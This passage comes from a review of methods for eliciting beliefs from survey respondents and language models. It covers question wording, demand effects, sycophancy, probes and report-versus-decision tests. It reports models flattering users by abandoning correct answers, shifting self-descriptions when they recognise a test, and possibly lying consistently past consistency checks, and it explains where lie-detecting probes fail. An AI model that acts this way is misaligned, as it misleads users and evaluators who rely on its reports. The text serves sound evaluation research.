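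The numbers printed next to the options can affect people's answers. When German adults rated their success in life from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. When the scale ran from −5 to 5 instead, only 13% chose one of the equivalent numbers, from −5 to 0. The lowest point was labeled "not at all successful" both times, but people took it to mean a lack of success when it was numbered 0 and outright failure when it was numbered −5. The change in numbering could therefore have changed the answers without changing respondents' beliefs about their lives.

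Some surveys first ask whether people have an opinion, to avoid collecting answers from those who don't. Schwarz and Hippler report that strongly worded versions of this question make people expect a difficult test. In one study, everyone who said they had no opinion gave one when the researchers then asked the actual question. They could have held that opinion all along or made it up on the spot.

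### Looking good and being helpful

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. It is hard to prove, even when it seems a likely explanation. For example, many people overstate how much television news they watch. In experiments within two representative surveys, the political scientist Markus Prior found that a wish to seem well informed did not explain the exaggeration. People could not remember how much news they had watched and used poor rules of thumb to estimate it.

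Paying people for accurate answers can help separate the two explanations, because it gives them a reason to drop an answer they don't believe. *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs* (Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2019) cites two 2015 studies which found that payment reduced partisan bias in answers about political facts. Some of the bias may therefore have been in what people reported rather than in what they believed. However, payment can also change beliefs. When Grewenig and colleagues paid Germans for accurate estimates of school spending, the estimates improved, apparently because people looked up the figure online. Encouraging a different group to use a search engine, without paying them for accuracy, had much the same effect.

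Experimenter demand is a different problem. It arises when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and try to help. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, model this with an equation that, in simplified form, is

$$r \approx a + \varphi\,E[h]$$

where *a* is the answer the participant would give with no wish to please and *h* is 1 if the researcher wants a high answer and −1 if the researcher wants a low one. *E*[*h*] is what the participant expects *h* to be, and φ is how far they would go to please. Suppose someone's natural answer is 20% and φ is 6 points. If they think there is a 75% chance that the researcher wants a high answer, *E*[*h*] is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and they answer 23%.

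The researcher sees only the 23%, but can tell one group of similar people that the researcher expects high answers and another that the researcher expects low ones. If both groups fully believe this, they answer 26% and 14%, and the answer they would give without any hint lies in between. This works if participants on average want to comply and the deliberate hint is at least as informative as any hints already in the study.

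De Quidt and colleagues tested how researchers' expectations affect answers, using eleven standard tasks and about 19,000 online participants. When they told one group that they expected higher numbers and another that they expected lower ones, the groups' answers differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When they instead told people that they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher or lower number, the average gap was 0.6, and it was more than 1 in the most sensitive task. If reported probabilities had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gaps would be about 3 and 15 points, but this is only an illustration because the tasks measured choices, such as how much money to give away, and not beliefs.

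The bounds also show which conclusions hold despite demand effects. In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Paying them by results raised their output by 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations under the bounds from the weaker hints, and by 0.23 to 1.21 under those from the stronger hints. So pay clearly increased effort, but the size of the increase is uncertain if demand effects could be strong.

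Grewenig and colleagues tested directly whether people adjust their stated beliefs to please researchers. They told some respondents that a correct answer about school spending was important to the researchers, and neither the estimates nor the response times changed. This is reassuring about pressure to be accurate, but the respondents had no hint about whether the researchers would welcome a high or a low estimate.

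### When the question changes what people do next

Being asked for a belief can also affect later behaviour, though the direction differs between experiments. In one game, four players can put tokens into a common pot, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. A player therefore loses 0.6 tokens overall for each one contributed, whatever the others do. Someone who has to predict the others' contributions may notice this and stop giving. That would fit Croson's finding that belief questions lowered contributions, and the title of her paper, *Thinking like a game theorist*. But many people are happy to give if others do, so predicting that others will give may encourage them.

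Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, found the opposite of Croson's result, but mainly when they paid for accurate predictions. Contributions tended to be higher in that case than when people made unpaid predictions or no predictions. The paid predictions were also more accurate and slightly more closely related to what people gave. So asking may matter less than how hard the payment makes people think about the other players. An experimenter who checks beliefs against actions needs a comparison group that isn't asked about its beliefs.

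### Does asking about extinction suggest it is likely?

In its survey of researchers, AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform them and how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Half of the respondents put the likelihood of such an outcome at 5% or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many questions took the danger for granted. For some, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich said almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion, and he declined to take part. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

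Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that the topic deserves at least one survey. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't address the complaint about how it was asked.

Telling respondents to assume that such machines will exist is harmless if everyone who quotes the answer repeats the assumption. Someone who gives a 5% risk on that assumption, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the machines will ever exist, puts the risk from them at 3%. The more difficult problem is that respondents who assume serious researchers ask relevant questions can take a survey about extinction as a sign that extinction is worth worrying about. AI Impacts asked about it in three ways and got similar medians, but all three versions mentioned extinction or something similarly bad. Asking respondents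 to list possible outcomes themselves would remove the hint, but people often leave out things they would endorse on a list.

Dietterich's refusal points to another possible bias. Of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited, 2,778 (about 14%) responded. If researchers who reject the premise tend not to respond, the average will be too high even when every respondent is candid. But Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation for a different reason, which was that she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her.

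At least one survey has directly tested the effect of wording on the general public. In 2018, 395 Americans typed in the chance that humans would "go extinct" or "be wiped out" within 50, 100 and 500 years. The medians were 1%, 5% and 20%, and the two phrases made no significant difference. But answers varied so much that the survey could easily have missed a 4-point difference in the 100-year mean, which was 16%. Both phrases also name the same disaster, so the survey didn't test whether naming it raises the estimates.

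The answer scale may matter more. In a 2013 survey by Randle and Eckersley in four English-speaking countries, the lowest answer was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". On this scale, 24% of people put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. Only 13% of the Americans who typed in a number gave an answer that high. The samples differ in other ways too, but labels like these make a 20% chance of extinction look like a modest answer.

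### When should a respondent defer?

The influence of the person asking is easier to measure in language models than in people, because an experimenter can change one sentence of the prompt and keep the rest the same. But a change in the answer isn't necessarily a distortion. If a user knows something about the subject, their opinion is evidence that a rational respondent should take into account.

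Suppose a model gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, and the user says, "I think it's true." If users like this one say so for 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the model should multiply its odds by 80/30:

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.8}{0.3} = \frac{16}{9}$$

which is a probability of 64%. Now suppose that the user would have said the same thing whether the claim was true or false, perhaps because they have a product to sell. The multiplier is 1, and the model should stay at 40%. It should also stay there if the user is only repeating what the model told them earlier, however knowledgeable they are, because the model would be counting its own evidence twice.

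An experimenter who only adds a user's opinion to the prompt and records how the model's answer shifts can't distinguish correct deference from error. The experiment also has to make clear how much the user knows. Even if a shift is clearly an error, the experimenter has to find out whether the model's estimate changed or it only gave an answer the user would like.

### Agreeable models and assigned characters

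Sycophancy is a model's tendency to match its answers to what the user seems to want or believe. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by telling models that an answer didn't seem right and asking whether they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. This shows how large the effect can be, but Claude 1.3 is long out of date, so the figure doesn't measure the effect in today's models.

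Some loss of confidence would have been reasonable, since people question wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose users challenge 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. A model that was 90% sure should then divide its odds of 9 to 1 by 3, which leaves it 75% sure, so it should keep its answer. Giving in almost every time is an error unless the model started with very little confidence.

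*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Bajaj and Tiganj in which models deferred more to an earlier answer if it was labelled as coming from a human expert. This is sensible if the label is true, but anyone can type it. In another 2026 study, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. A model that can't judge its sources may defer to the wrong ones, even if it reports the resulting answer honestly.

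An assigned persona changes the task. If a prompt tells a model to answer as a nervous investor, a high probability of a market crash may be an accurate portrayal of the investor and no evidence of what the model would say otherwise. The distortion occurs only if the elicitor takes the character's estimate for the model's own. (Role-play can also mislead probes that read a model's activations.)

Personas don't always make much difference. Jhang describes a 2026 experiment by Kamath and colleagues in which people and eight reasoning models judged everyday cause-and-effect scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100. The models favoured the ends of the scale much more than people did, and giving them personas had only a limited effect on this tendency. The experiment looked at the spread of answers, so it can't show how far a persona with strong opinions on a subject would move a model's estimate.

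### What a model has just discussed or read

Long conversations can also change a model's answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, had them debate, read or do online research, and then asked again. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed. In the "persuasion" column, another model spent ten rounds presenting facts for the opposite view:

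| | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

The columns on the left and right aren't directly comparable. The debates and persuasion attempts were about moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe, and the researchers chose requests that one model accepted and another refused. Models probably change their answers more often on such borderline cases than on others. The reading and research tasks were about political subjects such as gun control. Some answers would also have changed if the researchers had simply asked the same question twice. But this can't explain why the models' answers generally moved towards the politics of the text they read.

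These questions have no agreed answers, so the changes can't be scored as errors. A good argument is a reason to change one's mind, but the other model's disagreement alone isn't, because the researchers had told that model which side to take. In debates staged to find the truth, the debaters can make this worse by adapting their arguments to the judge.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models' actions changed, using tasks in which a choice, such as picking a vegan restaurant, implied a position. After the debates, GPT-5 changed 40.6% of these choices and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0%. GPT-5 changed its stated positions more often than that, and Claude Sonnet 4 much less often. Longer conversations also had more effect on actions, while most of the change in stated positions came early. This suggests that the models weren't just being polite, but it doesn't prove that their beliefs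 had changed, because the same conversation preceded both the statement and the action, and a model that was playing along could do so in both.

The researchers then tested whether particular facts in the texts were responsible by blanking out the sentences most closely related to each political question. Conservative texts changed Grok 4's position in 90% of cases, both in the original test and with the 200 most relevant sentences missing. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information. However, those 200 sentences on their own also changed Grok's position in 90% of cases. A text of up to 80,000 words can contain thousands of sentences, so much of the relevant information may have remained after the blanking.

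### Fact or hearsay

In October 2026, Jhang tested a subtler cue, the phrase that introduces a piece of news. Jhang gave most models 120 situations and the rest 240, each with one piece of news that made a statement more likely and one that made it less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water festival nearby should make rain seem less likely. One version of the prompt introduced the news with "Here is something else you learned", and the other with "Someone said that".

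When the prompt presented the news as fact, all 15 model configurations shifted their answers in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. When the prompt presented it as hearsay, 13 of them shifted 2.0 to 8.9 points less. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, shifted 25.3 points for fact and 19.9 for hearsay. The wording made no clear difference to gpt-oss-120b or to a small Qwen model.

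A smaller shift is what one would expect from a rational respondent. Suppose a piece of news is true in 80% of cases where the statement holds and 20% of cases where it doesn't. Starting from 50%, someone who learns it as fact should move to 80%. Now suppose that the speaker knows what happened 80% of the time, and otherwise has an even chance of saying the same thing. The probability should rise only to

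$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5}{(0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5) + (0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.5)} = 74\%$$

The data show only which direction each piece of news should move the answer, so they can't establish whether the models discounted hearsay by the right amount.

Hearsay should not reverse the direction of the shift unless the speaker is more likely to be wrong than right. Yet GPT-6.1 Sol moved the wrong way in 11.7% of cases with hearsay and 9.2% with facts. For the small model OLMo 2, the figures were 22.1% and 16.3%. Jhang concludes that the wording affects the direction of the shift as well as its size. Noise could produce the same result, because individual shifts vary around the average, and if the average is smaller, more of them will fall on the wrong side of zero.

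The models also discounted hearsay unevenly. GPT-6.1 Sol discounted it mainly when the news made a statement less likely, with its answers moving 16.5 points instead of 24.7. OLMo 2 discounted it only when the news made a statement more likely, with its answers moving 4.7 points instead of 14.4. If the models were only estimating how far to trust "someone", both kinds of news should have moved their answers less. Each prompt went to the model in a separate conversation and contained no user opinion, so these differences are more likely to come from how the models interpreted the evidence than from a tendency to agree with the user.

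### Models that recognise a test

A model may also answer differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In 2024, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave models a standard personality questionnaire and varied how many questions they showed at once. A model that sees only one question has little reason to suspect a test. When the models saw several, they recognised the questionnaire and described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Seeing more questions gives a model no new evidence about its own personality, so the shift looks like a change in what the model reports, much like social desirability bias in people.

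Newer models can recognise tests in more realistic settings. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues mixed records of tests with records of ordinary use and asked models which were which. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. But a model that recognises a test may not answer it differently, and neither study measured the probabilities that models assign to claims about the outside world.

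An elicitor could look for such an effect by adapting the method of de Quidt and colleagues. They would tell one copy of a model that the developers expect a high probability, and another copy that the developers expect a low one. If the two answers were close, guesses about the test's purpose could not have changed the original answer much. This inference holds only if the announcement is at least as informative as the clues the model already has, which is hard to guarantee when the model may have read about the test during training.

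## Comparing what a model says with what it does

A model that guesses what its developers hope to hear may change the probability it reports, but its decisions can provide other evidence of what it believes. Economists also check people's stated beliefs against their choices, but they usually assume that people prefer more money to less, which isn't a safe assumption about a language model. Yamin and colleagues therefore designed tests that work whatever the model wants, as long as it pursues some goal fairly consistently.

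Some researchers ask a model for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. A doctor who has just put a patient's risk of heart disease at 70% may feel bound to act on that number, and one who has just made a diagnosis may name a probability that justifies it. The two answers would then agree only because the doctor wanted to look consistent. A model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answer, so it can't adjust the new one to match.

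### Does the decision add information?

The method needs cases with outcomes that the experimenter knows and the model doesn't. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 60 of them have it. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses the disease in 50 of the 200. The 60 ill patients could be distributed in either of these ways:

| Decision | Patients | Ill, if the decision adds nothing | Ill, if the decision adds information |
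|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 50 | 15 (30%) | 30 (60%) |
| No heart disease | 150 | 45 (30%) | 30 (20%) |

In the last column, the patients with a diagnosis are three times as likely to be ill as the others, although the model gave them all the same probability. It must have used something about them that the 30% left out. If a stated probability *p* contains everything the model used, then for every decision *a*

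$$\Pr(\text{ill} \mid p, a) = \Pr(\text{ill} \mid p)$$

The test doesn't depend on the model's goals. A cautious model might diagnose at 10% and a bold one at 70%, but neither has a reason to treat two patients differently if it gives them the same probability of being ill. It may choose between them at random, but then its choice can't predict who is ill. The test doesn't depend on the accuracy of the model's estimate either. If 100 of the 200 patients had been ill, in equal proportions in both rows, the 30% estimate would be badly wrong, but the model would still pass.

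The test assumes that the value of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill. A model that placed extra value on diagnosing older people would fail the test, because older people are ill more often. Without this assumption, preferences alone could explain any pattern of decisions.

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes cases came from real data, and the other two sets from statistical models that an expert in children's medicine had built. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. To measure what the decision added, the researchers predicted the outcome from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much the decision reduced the squared error of the predictions, in percent. (In the invented example,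 the error falls from 0.21 to 0.18, or by 14%.)

| | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

Llama's stated probabilities left out the most information that its decisions revealed, mainly on diabetes. The other models' averages were much lower, and for DeepSeek and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning the margin of error included zero. But on heart disease, every model's decisions revealed a good deal that its stated probabilities did not. A more sensitive statistical test detected some extra information in the decisions for all 16 combinations of model and task.

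The models may have known more than they reported, but rounding could also produce this result. Suppose a model puts one patient at 28% and another at 32%, reports 30% for both, and diagnoses only above 30%. Its decisions then distinguish the two patients, even though it reported its beliefs as accurately as round numbers allow. Noise has a similar effect, because a noisy report and a separate decision are two imperfect measurements of the same belief, and two measurements usually predict better than one. The stated probabilities in this experiment varied by about 10 percentage points between repeats, so noise may well explain part of the result in the table.

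Miscalibration doesn't explain the missing information. Correcting the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies raised the estimate of missing information in 15 of the 16 combinations. The correction keeps the probabilities in order but often gives neighbouring ones the same value, so it can lose information but can't add any.

### Do decisions follow the stated probability?

An agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the test above, since its decisions would predict nothing. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require choices to shift consistently as the stated probability rises. Let *q*ₐ(*p*) be the share of cases with stated probability *p* in which the model makes decision *a*, and let *d*ₐ be how much more that decision is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Then the sum

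$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

must not fall as *p* rises. For example, let *d* be 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out. If the model diagnoses 10% of low-probability patients and defers on 20%, the sum is 0.20. If it diagnoses 50% of high-probability patients and defers on 30%, the sum is 0.65, so it has moved in the right direction.

Nobody knows what values a model attaches to these decisions, so a program searches for any values of *d* that make the sum rise across five groups of cases, ordered from lowest to highest stated probability. It clearly succeeded for nine of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with a sum that sometimes stays flat, and only Llama on fever violated the requirement. Llama still had the second-best average of the four models. Its decisions mostly followed its stated probabilities but also depended on information those probabilities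 left out.

This test is lenient because it assumes nothing about the model's goals. A model would also pass if it diagnosed the disease less often as its stated probability of the disease rose, because the program would infer that the model prefers wrong diagnoses.

Yamin and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, their two requirements are all that such data can test. They consider agents that choose the probabilities *q* of their actions to maximise

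$$\sum_a q_a\,U_a - C(q)$$

where *U*ₐ is the expected value of action *a* under the agent's beliefs, and *C* is a convex cost that can lead the agent to vary its choices instead of always taking the best action. If a model meets both requirements, some agent of this kind who sincerely held the stated beliefs would produce exactly the same data. But so could a model that lies consistently.

### One number behind sixteen answers

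When one report is compared with one decision, noise in either can look like inconsistency in the model. Smolin and Wilder instead treat every answer as a noisy reading of a single latent belief, the number *z* from the first section, and test how well that belief predicts answers they held back.

Each case comes with 16 questions. Three ask for a probability: one as a number, one as a range, and one as a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely". The other 13 ask for decisions. One of these is a plain choice, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, and the other 12 use the equivalent thresholds, error costs and bets from the first section, each at four levels from 5% to 33.3%.

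Smolin and Wilder used about two thirds of the 500 cases in each area to estimate how each question relates to the latent number *z*. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the withheld answers. They accounted for much less in weak models. Adding a second latent number or more flexible curves made no detectable difference.

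They also tried predicting answers to a type of question that the method had not been fitted to. For example, they fitted it to thresholds and error costs in two subject areas, then predicted bets in the third. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models but became considerably worse for weaker ones. Weak models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Their answers still rose and fell with *z*, but an observer needed examples of each type of question to know the models' cutoff for that type.

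For the best models, the stated probability was almost as useful as all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder measured how often each ranked two cases correctly and subtracted the 50% expected by chance. For example, if fifteen answers rank 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranks 87%, the stated probability recovers (87 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 92.5%, of the latent belief's predictive performance. The actual figure was above 90% for the best models and significantly lower for weak ones. Someone who wants to predict a strong model's decisions on such cases can therefore ask it for a probability.

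These results fit the idea that noise caused some of the failures in the medical tests. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' decisions contained little information about the outcome beyond what *z* already contained, less than 5% on their scale. But their scale, models and tasks differ from those of Yamin and colleagues. The decision they tested had also helped to determine *z*, which makes the test easier to pass.

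Separate conversations can also make a model's report and its decision disagree even if each faithfully reflects what the model had just concluded, because a model can reach a different belief each time it reasons. When Smolin and Wilder had each of two models answer every question from the end of the same passage of reasoning, the answers generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different passages, sometimes by a wide margin.

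### Bets against stated probabilities

Earlier work had found much less agreement. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for the probabilities of future events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave the models $100 to bet, with the site's own probability as the market price. A model that believes an event has probability *b* should bet on it when *b* is above the price *m*, and against it when *b* is below. To maximise its expected money, the model should bet everything. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should bet the fraction (*b* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) when betting on the event. With a belief of 60% and a price of 45.4%, that is about $27.

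Each model bet on the side implied by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Six of the seven models could evidently do the task, since they bet on the right side when the event was a fair coin landing heads.

The two questions weren't equivalent, because only the betting prompt included the market price. A sensible forecaster would take that price into account, but this can't explain the reversals. If the forecaster gives their own estimate weight *w* and the price the rest, the revised belief differs from the price by

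$$wb + (1 - w)m - m = w(b - m)$$

which has the same sign as before. The bet should get smaller but stay on the same side. Noise can reverse a bet when belief and price are close, but noise alone shouldn't make models disagree with themselves more than half the time.

Something systematic must have pushed the bets to one side. The example betting prompt that Pal and colleagues give contains a worked calculation ending in a bet on "Yes", which models may have imitated. Counting how many of the mismatched bets were on "Yes" would help test this. The models were at least consistent across bets, as the sides they chose under the two goals had a correlation of about 90%.

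Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. To be consistent on this test, a model only has to stick to its answers more often when it is more confident. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always became more likely to stick to its answers as its confidence rose, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent, though seven models are too few to draw much of a conclusion.

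The researchers suggest that the methods of asking may miss the belief that guides the action, or that the models may have no fixed belief. Smolin and Wilder reply to such findings that people contradict themselves too, so the question is whether a model's answers are coherent enough for a belief to predict them. Their bets, unlike the other study's, have no market price or worked example, and their strongest models are much newer. The studies may therefore disagree because of the prompts, the models or both.

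Newer models also show some mismatch. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let ten models answer difficult questions or abstain, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 67%, and with penalties of 10 or more, only 26% of its decisions matched its stated confidence.

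A simple program that applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence scored better than the model's own decisions. The models' reports therefore contained useful information that the models didn't use when deciding. Yamin and colleagues found the reverse, with decisions that reflected information missing from the reports. Not all models are insensitive to penalties, since the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the penalty rose.

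A model can also be predictable while ignoring its instructions. The main version of Smolin and Wilder's method estimates a separate threshold for each question. If a model accepts every bet with *z* above 40%, whatever the stated odds, the method estimates a threshold of 40% for each bet and predicts the answers well. Comparing the estimated thresholds with the instructed ones shows that the model is ignoring the odds.

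### Agreement without accuracy

A system can give coherent answers without having anything most people would call a belief. A pocket calculator that computed a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, and recommended screening above a cut-off, would do very well on these tests. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

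Their prompts may also inflate the agreement between reports and decisions, because every prompt told the model to reason before answering. A model deciding whether a risk is at least 20% will probably write down an estimate and compare it with 20%, so its decision is partly another verbalized probability. Asking for decisions without written reasoning would be a stricter test. The tasks were also narrow. Each involved a yes-or-no event, with only points in a prompt at stake. A model might act on different beliefs if its decision had real consequences.

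The answers may also agree because they are all distorted in the same way. If training makes a model speak and act as if a 10% risk were 30%, all 16 answers imply 30%, and so does *z*. Pooling more answers would not correct this. On the interpretationist view, 30% is the model's belief, and the only remaining question is whether that belief is accurate.

Some evidence suggests that models' reports and decisions share a component unrelated to accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence, then decide separately whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

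If models simply withhold answers below a certain confidence, their confidence will predict that decision better than it predicts correctness, because it determines the decision but only partly tracks the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models without extended reasoning, the rest still predicted the decision (median score 0.64) but hardly predicted correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as a readiness to stand by an answer than as an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

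However, a sincere but mistaken belief would produce the same pattern. Someone who wrongly feels sure of an answer will report high confidence and stand by that answer, so their confidence will predict their decision better than it predicts the truth. The result therefore shows that a close match between reports and decisions is weak evidence that the reports are accurate, but it doesn't show that the models misreported their beliefs.

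None of these comparisons can show whether confidence causes the decision. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) by changing the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it chose between answering and abstaining. They calculated the average difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more.

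That experiment was partly circular because the researchers had selected cases by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to abstaining. The difference in activations therefore partly reflected the tendency to abstain. Kumaran's later study avoided this problem by deriving a pattern linked to stated confidence from activations recorded just after Gemma 4 had answered, before any prompt mentioned abstaining. Adding that pattern still shifted the model's later decisions. In that model, at least, stated confidence and decisions seem to share an internal source, though it may have more to do with the model's commitment to its answer than with whether the answer is true.

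## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activations

A model that lies consistently can pass any test that compares its reports with its decisions. Its activations may still contain the truth, because a model probably has to represent a fact before it can say the opposite. Researchers build probes to find such representations. An elicitor with a probe may not have to ask the respondent anything, which removes the effects of answer scales, payment and politeness. But the elicitor has to make several new choices, and these can affect the result as much as the wording of a question affects the answer.

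### Building a probe

Suppose an elicitor wants to know which statements about geography a model takes to be true. They collect several hundred, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and label each one true or false. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer of the network, often at the last word. This gives a list *h* of perhaps a few thousand numbers per statement. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *w*₀ that bring

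$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + w_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

as close as possible to 1 for the true statements and to 0 for the false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and *p* depends only on how far a statement lies along it. Finally, the elicitor tries the probe on statements that played no part in the fitting.

Researchers usually score a probe by how well it ranks true statements above false ones. Its AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one true and one false statement, in which the true one gets the higher *p*. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. At 0, the false statement always gets the higher *p*, so the probe separates true from false statements perfectly but has its sign reversed.

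AUROC measures only how well *p* ranks true statements above false ones, so a high score doesn't make *p* a degree of belief. A probe that gave every true statement 0.98 and every false one 0.97 would score 1. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) found that the raw outputs of its probes were badly calibrated. An elicitor can rescale such outputs using questions with known answers, but this fits *p* to how often statements are true, which may differ from the model's degree of belief in them.

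How well a probe works also depends on the statements it is tested on. Mishra and colleagues fitted probes to four small models on answers to medical exam questions, then changed one thing at a time. Rewriting the same questions as patients' messages, clinical notes or casual chat lowered the AUROC by about 0.10 on average. Switching to other medical specialties lowered it by only 0.03, but switching to questions from two other collections lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21, and question format did not explain the loss. The probes also ranked answers no better than P(True), which doesn't require a probe.

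People usually supply the labels. If they make systematic errors, the probe can learn to predict their judgments, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again.

Turning a probe's score into a yes-or-no verdict also requires a threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which a probe had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies, with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms. The released code had set the threshold on individual tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

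### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A flexible enough classifier can learn almost anything from activations, including things the model makes no use of. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their probes labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, with 45 possible labels. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

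| | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it did nearly as well on random labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the activations. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. In the language model that Hewitt and Liang studied, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

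Testing a probe on random labels has its own weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn the task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe and never from the representation.

A bigger limitation for belief elicitation is that a control task can't show which of several related properties a probe detects, so researchers have to design a control for each property they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when inserted elsewhere. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone.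 The paper ruled this out by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. The probes scored 0.26 to 0.28 higher on average with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. A probe for truth would need controls for many more properties.

### Looking for truth without labels

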